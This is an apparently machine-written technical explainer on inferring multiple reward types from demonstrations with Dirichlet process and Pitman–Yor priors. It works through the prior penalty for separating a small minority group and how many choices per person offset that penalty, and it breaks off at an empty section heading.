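# How Many Demonstrations a Small Group Needs to Be Recognised Under Dirichlet Process and Pitman–Yor Priors

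## Reward types, demonstrations and priors over groupings

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do. They produce a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, which a robot or program can use to copy or assist the people observed. Most of these methods assume that all those people have the same reward function. If their reward functions differ, the learner also has to sort the people into groups, usually without knowing how many groups to look for. The Dirichlet process and the Pitman–Yor process are two probability models for this kind of grouping. Both leave the number of groups open and favour big groups, so the learner needs a certain amount of evidence before it recognises a small one.

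A reward type is a reward function shared by a group of demonstrators, the people or agents whose behaviour the learner observes. Suppose there are 100 demonstrators, and each chooses between going left and going right T times. Ninety-five have one reward type and go left 80% of the time. The other five have a different one and go left 40% of the time. The learner is not told that there are two types or which demonstrators are in the minority. Let N be the number of demonstrators, b the number in the minority group and p = b/N their share, so here N = 100, b = 5 and p = 0.05.

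### From choices to rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the definition of the problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 1998. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its environment. The model is normally a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. With a reward function as well, one can compute Q\*(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In the left-or-right case a choice has no later consequences, so Q\* is the reward for going left or right.

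People don't reliably take the best action, and a model without room for mistakes would give most real records a probability of zero. Ramachandran and Amir therefore make better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The sum runs over the actions a′ available in s, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good ones. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost never errs when β is very large. This is called the Boltzmann-rational model. Because the model is exponential in value, adding a fixed amount to one action's value multiplies the odds of choosing it by a fixed factor. With β = 1, a majority member's 4-to-1 odds of choosing left mean that the reward for left exceeds the reward for right by ln 4, or about 1.39. A minority member's 2-to-3 odds mean a difference of about −0.41.

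Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout and is no longer exploring the environment. This lets them treat the choices as independent given the reward function, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of the likelihoods of its choices.

Even a very long record of the choices in the example fixes only the product of β and the reward difference, so somebody who goes left 40% of the time may mildly prefer right and choose carefully, or strongly prefer right and choose carelessly. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the wider problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir draw a four-state decision process in which at least three quite different kinds of reward explain the same behaviour. They therefore compute a probability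 distribution over reward functions, rather than looking for a single one, by multiplying a prior by the likelihood above.

### One reward for everybody

Suppose the learner ignores the possibility of different reward types and fits one reward to all 100 × T choices. The Boltzmann-rational formula is what economists call a logit model. Bierlaire's course note *Maximum likelihood estimation* shows that, at the best fit of such a model, the average attributes of the chosen options are the same under the model as in the sample. In the running example the only attribute is whether the option is "left", and the pooled share of left choices is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.78. The fitted reward difference is therefore ln(0.78/0.22), about 1.27, which is slightly too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority, who prefer right. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric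 Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, call the result of such a fit "an average that represents nobody", and here no demonstrator goes left 78% of the time.

The outcome is often described as the "average reward", which is slightly misleading because the fit averages behaviour. The two values are close here: the mean of the 100 reward differences is 1.30, and the fitted difference is 1.27. They would move apart if the minority disliked left more strongly, because the strength of that dislike barely affects the pooled fit. Once the minority never went left, the pooled share would be 76% and couldn't drop any further, but the mean reward difference would keep falling and turn negative when the minority's own difference fell below about −26.

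Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for learning from comparisons between pairs of options. When the data do not record who made each comparison, the fitted utility ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others, and this ranking can differ from the one by expected utility. Their example is an imagined chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot offer less of that information, which helps most users slightly but severely harms the students who depend on it.

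Different rewards need not belong to different people, however. For *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) visited a shed where workers sort onions and saw them mix two common techniques. Sometimes a worker picked up a few onions and inspected them, and sometimes the worker just rolled the onions along to expose more of their surface, which is quicker but less accurate. Arora and colleagues model each technique as the product of its own reward function and argue that a single reward function could not explain the mixture accurately. A "minority reward type" can therefore be a group of people, as in the left-or-right case, or a habit that many people occasionally follow. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone worried about whose wishes a machine serves.

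### A mixture with an open number of rewards

One option is to fit every demonstrator separately. With T = 10, this estimates a majority member's share of left choices poorly, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and it ignores the 94 other people who want the same thing. In 2011 Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf improved on this by linking the separate reward functions through a common prior, but they did not group them. The same year, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues formed groups by alternating between assigning trajectories to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward. Their method needs the number of clusters as an input, which is hard to supply when the analyst is trying to discover whether a minority exists. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports experiments in which guessing too low or too high harmed the results.

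Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replace the fixed number of clusters with a Dirichlet process. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution whose draws are themselves distributions, in this case over reward functions. Its base distribution describes what a new reward function tends to look like before any data are seen; Choi and Kim mostly use an independent normal distribution for each component of the reward. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how readily new clusters form. Each draw puts all its weight on a countable list of reward functions, even when the base distribution is smooth, so two demonstrators can have exactly the same reward function. Demonstrators who share a reward function form a cluster.

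As a recipe for producing data, the model runs like this:

1. Give each trajectory a cluster label.
2. Draw one reward function for each cluster from the base distribution.
3. Generate the choices in each trajectory with the Boltzmann-rational formula, using the reward of its cluster.

The learner observes only the output of step 3 and infers the labels and the rewards together from it. A partition is one way of dividing the demonstrators into clusters, and the inference gives a probability distribution over partitions. Each cluster in a partition is a hypothesised group that may or may not match a real reward type.

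The recipe uses trajectories because Choi and Kim group trajectories, not people. They assume that the reward stays the same within a trajectory, and they use no information about which agent produced it. Each trajectory therefore counts as a separate demonstrator, and a trajectory of H steps supplies T = H choices. This matters when one person contributes several trajectories. If each demonstrator makes ten choices and every record is cut into five pieces of two choices, the minority consists of 25 trajectories among 500. Its share is still 5%, and the total number of choices has not changed. But each piece provides only two choices as evidence of which group it belongs to, and the model cannot use the fact that five of the pieces came from the same person. When the data identify who made each choice, the learner can keep each person's choices together as one record, and the left-or-right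 case assumes this.

### Two seating rules

Step 1 of the recipe does not specify how the labels are generated, which is the part that matters most for small groups. The Dirichlet process implies a rule for generating them called the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant one by one and choose tables, which represent clusters. With n − 1 customers already seated, of whom n_k sit at table k, the next customer joins table k with probability n_k/(n − 1 + α) and opens a new table with probability α/(n − 1 + α).

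With α = 1 in the Chinese restaurant process, demonstrator 1 opens a table. Demonstrator 2 joins it or opens another, each with probability 1/2. If demonstrator 2 joins, demonstrator 3 joins the table of two with probability 2/3 or opens a new one with probability 1/3. If demonstrator 3 opens a new table, demonstrator 4 joins the table of two with probability 2/4, joins the table of one with probability 1/4, or opens a third with probability 1/4. If demonstrator 4 joins the table of two, the tables hold three and one, and the probabilities for demonstrator 5 are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for a new table. Demonstrator 5 is therefore three times as likely to join the larger table as the smaller one, although we have not yet looked at any of the demonstrators' choices. Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010), in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*, stress this "rich-get-richer"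 property and note that work on clustering has paid it little attention.

The order in which people arrive does not change the probability of a seating. In the seating above, the loner arrived third, when a table of two already existed, and the probability is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. If the loner had come last, after three people who sat together, it would have been 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It means that the prior probability of a partition depends only on the sizes of its clusters, and that any demonstrator can be treated as the last to arrive.

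Choi and Kim's algorithm relies on this. It takes one trajectory out, proposes a new label for it by the seating rule, and compares how well the trajectory's choices fit the rewards of the proposed and old clusters. It always accepts the proposal if the fit is better, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the proposal is a new cluster, the algorithm first draws a reward for it from the base distribution. After a pass through all the trajectories, it adjusts the rewards and starts again. Over many rounds, the time a trajectory spends in a cluster reflects the cluster's size multiplied by the fit. In the running example, if the other four minority trajectories already share a cluster when the fifth is taken out, the existing clusters have 95 and 4 members, and the fit has to make up for that difference in size.

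The Pitman–Yor process adds a second parameter, the discount σ, with 0 ≤ σ < 1, to the concentration parameter, here written θ, which must be greater than −σ. With K tables in use, the nth customer joins table k with probability (n_k − σ)/(n − 1 + θ) and opens a new one with probability (θ + Kσ)/(n − 1 + θ). The discount therefore moves σ of weight from each occupied table to the option of opening a new one. Setting σ = 0 recovers the Dirichlet process, and exchangeability holds for the Pitman–Yor process too. Pitman and Yor (1997) studied the distribution behind this rule in *The Two-Parameter Poisson–Dirichlet Distribution Derived from a Stable Subordinator*, and explained it using an infinite population divided into many species, where a sampler meets the common species early and often.

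| Next demonstrator's move | Dirichlet process, α = 1 | Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of 3 and 1: join the 3 | 60% | 50% |
| Clusters of 3 and 1: join the 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Clusters of 3 and 1: open a new one | 20% | 40% |
| Clusters of 95 and 4: join the 95 | 95% | 94.5% |
| Clusters of 95 and 4: join the 4 | 4% | 3.5% |
| Clusters of 95 and 4: open a new one | 1% | 2% |

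### Existence, membership and content

"Recognising" the five minority demonstrators could mean three different things, and they call for different amounts of data.

If every demonstrator in this example makes only one choice, we can't tell whether a second reward type exists. Ninety-five people who go left 80% of the time and five who go left 40% of the time produce the same data as 100 people who go left 78% of the time, and adding more demonstrators of both kinds doesn't help. Only repeated choices by the same demonstrator reveal that people vary more than a single reward type allows.

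A learner can have good evidence that a minority exists and still be unsure about many of the individuals in it. With T = 10, suppose the learner is given both reward types and assigns everyone who went left five times or fewer to the minority. Under the binomial distribution, it would correctly assign about four of the five minority members, but would also include about three members of the majority who happened to go right unusually often. Katupilla and Lakshminath report something similar from a simulation with three reward types, where their sampler found the right number of clusters but put many trajectories in the wrong ones.

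Even a learner given the correct list of the five minority members would remain partly uncertain about what they want. Five people with ten choices each make 50 choices, which give an estimate of the share of left choices with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 40% is a range of 26% to 54%, so the learner would know that these five differ from the majority but could not yet be sure that they prefer right.

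## What the prior charges for keeping a small group apart

The seating rule gives the probabilities for one demonstrator at a time, and multiplying them gives the prior probability of a whole partition. Whether the five minority members end up in their own cluster depends on how the prior probability of the partition that keeps them apart from the rest compares with that of the partition that puts all 100 people together.

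### The probability of a whole partition

Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, multiply the probabilities of all the customers' table choices and then group the factors by table. For a table that ends up with n_k people, the first person contributes α to the numerator, the second contributes 1 because one person is already there, the third contributes 2, and so on up to n_k − 1. The product of these factors is α × (n_k − 1)!.

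The denominators don't depend on the tables at all. The ith person to enter contributes i − 1 + α whichever table he or she chooses, so the N denominators multiply to the same number for every seating. With K clusters, the result is

P(partition) = α^K × (n_1 − 1)! × … × (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1)(α + 2) … (α + N − 1)]

The formula does not depend on the order of arrival. For three people at one table and one at another, with α = 1, it gives 2! × 0!/(1 × 2 × 3 × 4) = 1/12, the same probability we found earlier for both orders of arrival. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012), in *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, reach the same formula and call it by its standard name, the exchangeable partition probability function.

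A learner could in principle apply the formula to every partition, but 100 people can be partitioned in more than 10^115 ways. Grazian (2023) notes in *A review on Bayesian model-based clustering* that the number is unmanageable even for small samples. Comparing two partitions is much easier because most of the formula cancels.

### Apart or merged

Let a = N − b be the number of people in the majority. If everyone is in one cluster, the numerator is α(N − 1)!. If the minority is separate, it is α²(a − 1)!(b − 1)!. The denominators are identical, so the prior odds of keeping the minority apart are

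α (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (N − 1)! = α Γ(a) Γ(b) / Γ(a + b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for a positive whole number n. The factor α is the weight for opening the second cluster. Γ(b) is the product of the weights 1, 2, …, b − 1 with which the other minority members join the first one, and Γ(a) is the same product for the majority. Γ(a + b) is the product of the weights 1, 2, …, N − 1 that would apply if everyone joined a single cluster. The odds are small because the weights for joining the minority start again from 1 instead of continuing from the majority's size. With α = 1, N = 100 and b = 5, the odds are (1 × 2 × 3 × 4)/(95 × 96 × 97 × 98 × 99), or about 1 in 358 million.

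The splitting penalty is minus the natural logarithm of these odds. It is measured in nats, and each nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. In the running example, the penalty is 19.7 nats. Evidence from the demonstrators' choices adds up on the same scale, so the choices must favour separation by more than 19.7 nats for the separate partition to become more probable than the merged one.

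*Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model* (Jain and Neal, 2007) uses this ratio in an algorithm that can split a cluster, or merge two, in a single move. Its version also includes the prior density of each cluster's parameters, which here would be the parameters of its reward function. In the derivation, the terms for clusters that the move doesn't change cancel out. Strictly, N is therefore the size of the cluster that might split, and it equals the total number of demonstrators only when everyone else is in that cluster. If 1,000 demonstrators already form ten clusters of 100, separating five people from one of those clusters lowers the log prior by 19.7 nats, the same as if the other 900 people did not exist.

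### One member at a time

We can derive the 19.7 nats by starting with all 100 people in one cluster and moving the five out one at a time. Because the prior is exchangeable, we can treat each of the five as the last to arrive and take the weights from the seating rule.

| Minority member | Weight for staying with the large cluster | Weight for leaving it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 1 (this is α) | 4.60 |
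| Second | 98 | 1 | 4.58 |
| Third | 97 | 2 | 3.88 |
| Fourth | 96 | 3 | 3.47 |
| Fifth | 95 | 4 | 3.17 |
| All five | | | 19.70 |

The last of these steps is the case from the previous section, with clusters of 95 and 4. The prior penalty for moving a fifth member into the cluster that already holds the other four is only 3.2 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for moving the first member out of the large cluster.

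The concentration parameter α appears only in the first row because, once the first member has started a cluster, each later member joins with weight equal to the number of people already in it. Doubling α reduces the penalty for splitting by 0.7 nats, whether the minority has five members or fifty. Raising α from 1 to 10 reduces the 19.7-nat penalty by 2.3 nats.

If the five minority members each had their own cluster instead, α would enter the prior five times. At α = 1, the penalty would be 22.9 nats, a little more than for keeping them together as a group of five. At α = 10, it would be 11.4 nats, compared with 17.4 for the group. The two arrangements are equally probable at an α of about 2.2. Above that value, the prior gives more probability to five isolated individuals than to one group of the same five, so a large α is a clumsy way to help a minority that really does share a reward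 function.

The order of the rows also matters for any algorithm that moves one demonstrator at a time, as Choi and Kim's does. Suppose each minority member's choices favour separation by 4.2 nats, and ignore any uncertainty about the rewards. All five members together then favour it by 21 nats, which is enough to outweigh the prior. But the prior penalty for each of the first two moves is more than 4.2 nats, and the separate cluster doesn't become more probable than the merged one until the fourth member has joined it. An algorithm that starts with everyone together must first pass through partitions less probable than the one it started from, which may take a long time.

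A group that is missing from an algorithm's output may still have had enough evidence behind it. Jain and Neal clustered 74 beetles of three species from six body measurements, with α = 1 and all the beetles starting in one cluster. A standard sampler that moved beetles one at a time still had them all in one cluster after 5,000 rounds, while a sampler with split and merge moves found three clusters matching the species within the first 20. The priors for the cluster parameters were an obstacle as well as the seating weights. When Jain and Neal chose priors that better reflected the data, the one-at-a-time sampler found the three species almost immediately, but it then got stuck in a less probable arrangement with two clusters. None of the species was a small minority, since even the rarest supplied 21 of the 74 beetles.

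### Why the cost depends on the group's share

The exact formula hides a simple pattern. When the minority is small, the numbers from 95 to 99 in the running example are all close to N, so their logarithms add up to about b ln N. Stirling's approximation, ln b! ≈ b ln b − b, takes care of the factorial. At α = 1 this gives

splitting cost per minority member ≈ ln(N/b) + 1

Since N/b is 1/p, the penalty per member depends on the group's share of the demonstrators. The first term is roughly the penalty for the last member to join. The extra 1 reflects the larger penalties for earlier members, who join when the cluster is smaller. The table compares the approximation with the exact result for α = 1.

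| Demonstrators (N) | Minority (b) | Share | Splitting cost (nats) | Per member | ln(N/b) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.6 | 4.60 | 5.61 |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 19.7 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 32.7 | 3.27 | 3.30 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 31.3 | 6.27 | 6.30 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 199.5 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 42.9 | 8.57 | 8.60 |

The approximation is good except for a group of one, where Stirling's formula is too crude. The total penalty for keeping a group of ten separate is larger than for a group of five, but the penalty per person is smaller.

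The prior penalty for putting five people in their own cluster is 19.7 nats among 100 demonstrators and 31.3 nats among 1,000, although nothing about the five has changed. Every tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 nats per minority member. With clusters of 95 and 5, the next demonstrator joins the majority with weight 95, but if everyone is in one cluster, the next demonstrator joins it with weight 100. A new majority member is therefore slightly more probable under the merged partition, and the next one adds ln(100/95), about 0.05 nats, to the penalty. These small increases add up over 900 people. If a team doubles its dataset by recruiting only from the majority, each minority member's choices must supply about 0.7 nats more evidence for the split.

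If the team recruits in proportion instead, the penalty per member hardly changes, from 3.94 nats for five people in 100 to 3.99 for 50 in 1,000. The total penalty grows roughly in proportion to N, while α's contribution stays at ln α, so α matters less as N grows. Rajkowski (2018), in *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture*, proves a result of this kind for clusters with normally distributed data. As the sample grows, the most probable partition approaches one that maximises a measure of fit plus the sum of P ln P over the clusters, where P is each cluster's share. This limit does not involve α, and the result holds for data from a continuous distribution on a bounded region.

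For shares of 95% and 5%, the same sum is −0.1985, compared with zero for a single cluster. Over 1,000 demonstrators, that amounts to 198.5 nats of the exact 199.5-nat penalty for splitting. The limit assumes that the minority keeps its share, so it does not apply to a group that stays at five people while the majority grows.

### What "rich get richer" means

In one sense the Dirichlet process favours small groups alongside large ones over equal groups, although the results above might suggest the opposite. Lee and Sang (2022), in *Why the Rich Get Richer?*, say that a prior has the rich-get-richer property if, of two partitions with the same number of clusters, it gives more probability to the one with less even sizes. The Dirichlet process has this property. Moving one person from a cluster of size b to a larger one of size a multiplies the partition's probability by a/(b − 1), so a particular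 division into 96 and 4 is 95/4, or about 24, times as probable as a particular division into 95 and 5.

Lee and Sang also prove that a prior must either favour uneven cluster sizes or be neutral between even and uneven ones if it meets two conditions. The first is that the probability of a partition depends on the number of clusters and a product of factors, one for each cluster's size. The second is that adding more people leaves the probabilities for the earlier ones unchanged.

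By this standard, separating a particular 50 people from the other 50 carries a penalty of 70 nats, more than three times the penalty for separating five from 95. But each of those 50 people has to supply only 1.4 nats of evidence to offset it, while each of the five has to supply 3.9. The difficulty for a small group is that its total penalty, though smaller, is divided among very few people.

Small groups are not generally unlikely under the prior. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, writes the expected number of clusters as the sum of each person's chance of starting a new one. At α = 1, the ith person's chance is 1/i, so the expected number of clusters for 100 people is 5.2. The probability that all 100 share a single cluster is 1%. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, show that, for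 a given number of clusters, the probability of a set of sizes is proportional to one divided by their product. Most of the probability therefore goes to partitions with a few large clusters and many very small ones. Wallach and colleagues quote a large-sample approximation of α/M for the expected number of clusters of size M, which gives 0.2 clusters of exactly five people at α = 1.

The prior's penalty for separating five particular people from the rest is 19.7 nats, or odds of 1 in 358 million, but there are about 75 million ways to choose five people from 100. Adding up the odds for all of those choices gives 0.21, so before any data are observed, the prior makes "some five people are apart from the rest" about a fifth as probable as "everyone is together". The corresponding figure for some even split into 50 and 50 is 0.02. Of the 19.7 nats, 18.1 are the logarithm of the number of possible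 groups of five, and only 1.6 are a penalty for having a group of that size at all. *On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters in Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2019) adds up the same ratio over every way of splitting a cluster, including each split's fit to the data, to compare the probabilities of different numbers of clusters.

The larger part of the penalty is justified because it guards against coincidences. Even if all 100 demonstrators had the same reward function, some would go right unusually often by luck, and the five most unusual records would look like a group. The learner needs this protection because it chooses among 75 million possible groups of five. With 1,000 demonstrators, that number rises to about 8 trillion, which accounts for most of the penalty's growth with N.

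The protection is excessive, however, when an analyst has good reason to suspect particular people in advance. If the five are the only left-handed workers in a factory, their group deserves more attention than most of the other 75 million groups of five. The standard Dirichlet process gives every group of five the same prior probability, so it can't use that information. Grazian describes priors that use it by making people with similar recorded characteristics more likely to share a cluster.

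These penalties are all finite, so a small group can always overcome them with enough evidence. For fixed N, b and α, the penalty for splitting stays the same however many choices each demonstrator makes, while the evidence that separates two different reward types grows, on average, with every choice the minority makes.

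## How much evidence demonstrations supply

In the left-or-right example, a choice of right has probability 0.6 under the minority's reward and 0.2 under the majority's. Each time somebody goes right, the odds that this person has the minority's reward triple. A choice of left has probability 0.4 against 0.8, so it halves those odds. On the scale of the splitting cost, right adds ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and left takes away ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Minority members go right 60% of the time, so each of their choices adds on average

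0.6 × 1.10 − 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.38 nats

This average is the information per choice, D. Statisticians know it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the minority's choice probabilities and the majority's. When people face several situations, D averages over them:

D = Σ_s w(s) Σ_a P_min(a | s) ln [P_min(a | s) / P_maj(a | s)]

Here w(s) is the share of the minority's choices made in situation s, and P_min and P_maj are the minority's and majority's choice probabilities. A situation adds little to D if the minority rarely meets it or if the two groups act alike in it.

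The likelihood of a trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a method for clustering trajectories by reward, writes the likelihood as the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions and transitions. If everybody acts in the same environment, the starting-state and transition probabilities are the same under either reward, so they cancel in the comparison and leave only the action probabilities.

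Together, the b minority members supply bTD nats of evidence on average. If the learner already knew both rewards, overcoming the 19.7-nat penalty for splitting off five people among 100 would take 19.7/(5 × 0.38), or a little over ten, choices from each of the five.

### The cost of learning a second reward

In practice the learner has to infer the minority's reward from the same choices it is predicting, so its early predictions are poor. Suppose the base distribution treats every share of left choices between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The learner then gives the new cluster's first choice a probability of 1/2. After r right choices out of n, it gives right a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) on the next choice. If the five members make 12 choices each and choose right 36 times out of 60, the total log probability of the choices is 1.85 nats lower under these predictions than under a constant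 prediction of 60% right, and this difference is the fitting loss.

With d adjustable parameters in the reward function, the predictions after i choices typically fall short by about d/(2i) nats per choice. Adding this up over the group's bT choices gives

fitting cost ≈ (d/2) ln(bT) + c

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a 1/n rate for a single expert whose reward is a weighted sum of features. The divergence between the expert's trajectories and the fitted model's approaches the lowest level the model can reach, and the excess over that level shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories.

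The term c depends on how much probability the base distribution gives to rewards like the minority's. It is about −0.2 for the uniform distribution above. If the difference in reward between left and right instead has a normal distribution centred on zero, c is about −0.6 with a standard deviation of 1 and about 1.6 with a standard deviation of 10, because the wider distribution puts most of its probability on preferences far stronger than anyone's. An analyst who picks a very wide base distribution to stay neutral therefore increases the penalty for new clusters. This increase of 2.2 nats hardly matters for one parameter, but Katupilla and Lakshminath's grid world has 16 features. Making the base distribution ten times as wide for all of them would add up to 37 nats, nearly twice the splitting penalty in the running example. The increase is smaller if the group's choices give no information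 about some of the features, since a feature that doesn't affect the predictions adds no penalty.

Members of a group share the fitting penalty. The 1.85-nat penalty is 0.37 nats per person for a group of five, whereas the penalty for a lone dissenter with 15 choices is about 1.2. The gap widens with richer rewards. For d = 10, ignoring c, the penalty for five people with 12 choices each is 20.5 nats, or 4.1 per person, compared with 12.4 for one person with 12 choices.

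Fitting more rewards can also worsen results for methods that don't use a Dirichlet process. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tests reward models for language models on comparisons from simulated users. Fitting two user types beats one pooled model, but fitting three or five does worse. The paper suggests this may be because there are then fewer users per type to learn from, or because the fitting algorithm stopped at a poor solution.

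Zhu and colleagues choose the number of rewards with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which applies a penalty of half the logarithm of the number of trajectories for each parameter. In their study of 140 autumn migration tracks of white storks, they selected four reward classes with the BIC. A fifth would have had to improve the log-likelihood by about 17 nats, however few birds belonged to it. Small classes incur a separate penalty in the likelihood, because the model multiplies each class's probability by its share of the population.

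### How many choices a minority needs

A minority group becomes more probable as a separate cluster than as part of the majority when

bTD > splitting cost + (d/2) ln(bT) + c

In the running example, d = 1 and c = −0.2, so the condition gives about 11 choices per member for a group of five among 100 and about 15 for a group of one.

We can check this exactly, because the left-or-right example has a simple formula for the probability of a cluster's choices once we average over all the rewards it might have. For a cluster with L choices of left and R of right, and the uniform base distribution, this is the Beta–binomial result

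P(choices) = L! R! / (L + R + 1)!

Suppose everyone makes 12 choices, in exactly the expected proportions. The minority then has 24 lefts and 36 rights, and the majority has 912 lefts and 228 rights. The log ratio of the two clusters' joint probability to that of a single cluster with 936 lefts and 264 rights is 19.6 nats in favour of separation. The prior penalty for splitting is 19.7 nats, so the odds are almost even. They would be exactly even at 12.1 choices per person.

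The approximate condition is slightly too low because it compares the minority with a majority that goes left 80% of the time. If the learner merges the groups, it refits the shared reward, which then predicts left 78% of the time. This fits the minority's choices slightly better, so separating the groups gains about 0.36 nats per minority choice instead of 0.38.

The next table applies the same calculation to other groups, with α = 1 throughout.

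| Demonstrators (N) | Minority (b) | Splitting cost (nats) | Choices per person for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 32.7 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 199.5 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 42.9 | 23.6 |

Five people among 10,000 need about twice as many choices each as five among 100, although their share is a hundred times smaller. The penalty for splitting off a group grows with the logarithm of the number of people, N, while the evidence for the group grows in direct proportion to the number of choices per person, T. A team worried about missing a small group can therefore make that much less likely by collecting more choices from the same people.

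### Beyond even odds

Twelve choices each supply just enough evidence on average, but real choices vary around the expected proportions, so a minority of five will pass the threshold only about half the time. Its 60 choices supply 22.9 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 nats.

A cautious analyst might want the separate partition to have a 95% posterior probability when the merged partition is the only alternative. This means odds of 19 to 1, which require 2.9 nats more evidence than the break-even point. The analyst might instead plan a study so that a real minority has a 90% chance of passing the threshold. That takes more choices, because the average evidence must exceed the threshold by about 1.3 standard deviations.

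| Target | Five people among 100 | One person among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, choices in expected proportions | 12 | 15 |
| 95% posterior probability, choices in expected proportions | 14 | 24 |
| 90% chance that separation is the more probable | 18 | 30 |

The lone dissenter needs only a few more choices than a group member to reach even odds of being recognised, but many more to be reasonably sure of it. A single choice of right or left shifts the evidence by far more than the average gain of 0.38 nats, and these swings average out less over one person's 15 choices than over a group's 60. To reach a 90% chance rather than even odds, the group needs 1.5 times as many choices and one person needs about twice as many.

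These figures compare only two groupings, one with the correct five people in a group of their own and one with everyone merged. A learner must also consider groupings that are nearly right, such as one that leaves out a member whose choices happened to look like the majority's.

### Why some choices say little

Most everyday situations don't separate people with different rewards. Two drivers may both take the motorway, one to save time and the other to avoid cyclists, and their routes will be identical until the motorway closes. If the two types in the running example act alike in nine situations out of ten and differ as before in the tenth, D falls from 0.38 to 0.038 nats. Five people then need at least 120 choices each instead of 12.

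The environment can accidentally hide a difference between types. Katupilla and Lakshminath rewarded one of their simulated types for being near blue objects, but the random layout of their default grid contained none. This left only a tendency to avoid red, which overlapped with another type's behaviour.

Real behaviour can overlap just as much. In *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, Miles and Webber (2024) cut the listening histories of ten users of the music service Last.fm into 75 segments each and tried to group the segments by user. With segments of 100 steps, where each step was a change of genre, they misclassified 45%. With 250 steps they misclassified 30%, and most of the errors involved four users with similar tastes.

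D also falls when people choose less reliably. In the next table, both groups' rewards stay fixed while β, the reliability parameter of the Boltzmann-rational model, varies for everyone.

| β | Majority goes left | Minority goes left | D (nats) | Choices each for even odds (b = 5, N = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 47% | 0.025 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 45% | 0.10 | 47 |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.38 | 12 |
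| 2 | 94% | 31% | 1.36 | 3.5 |

When β is small, D is roughly proportional to β², so people who are half as reliable need about four times as many choices to be recognised. D also depends heavily on how the majority behaves. If the majority keeps β = 1 and the minority chooses completely at random, D is still 0.22 nats, because a person who goes right half the time is unusual among people who rarely do.

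That last case shows a weakness of D, which records any difference in behaviour, including a difference in how carefully people choose. Someone who goes left 60% of the time may have the majority's reward and a β of 0.29, yet each of this person's choices supplies 0.10 nats of evidence for a separate cluster. Choi and Kim's model uses one β for everybody, so it can only explain such a person with a different reward. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) examines whether robots and programs that learn from a crowd's comparisons can tell minority feedback from feedback that is merely noisy.

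Zhu and colleagues cluster people by reward and temperature (1/β) at the same time. In the stork data, the best single-temperature model had a BIC 179 points worse than the chosen three-temperature model, or about 90 nats after halving. Adding more reward classes didn't close the gap. This is good evidence that, at least in birds, some apparent differences in goals can be differences in consistency.

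Because of degeneracy, D is exactly zero for some pairs of rewards, and no amount of data from the same environment will separate them. One cause is the trade-off between β and the size of the reward. Another is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for the current state and subtracts the discounted bonus for the next state. Merging two such types is harmless for a program that only copies behaviour in the same environment, but it may do harm if the environment changes, because different actions can then be best under the two rewards.

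### Diagnostic situations

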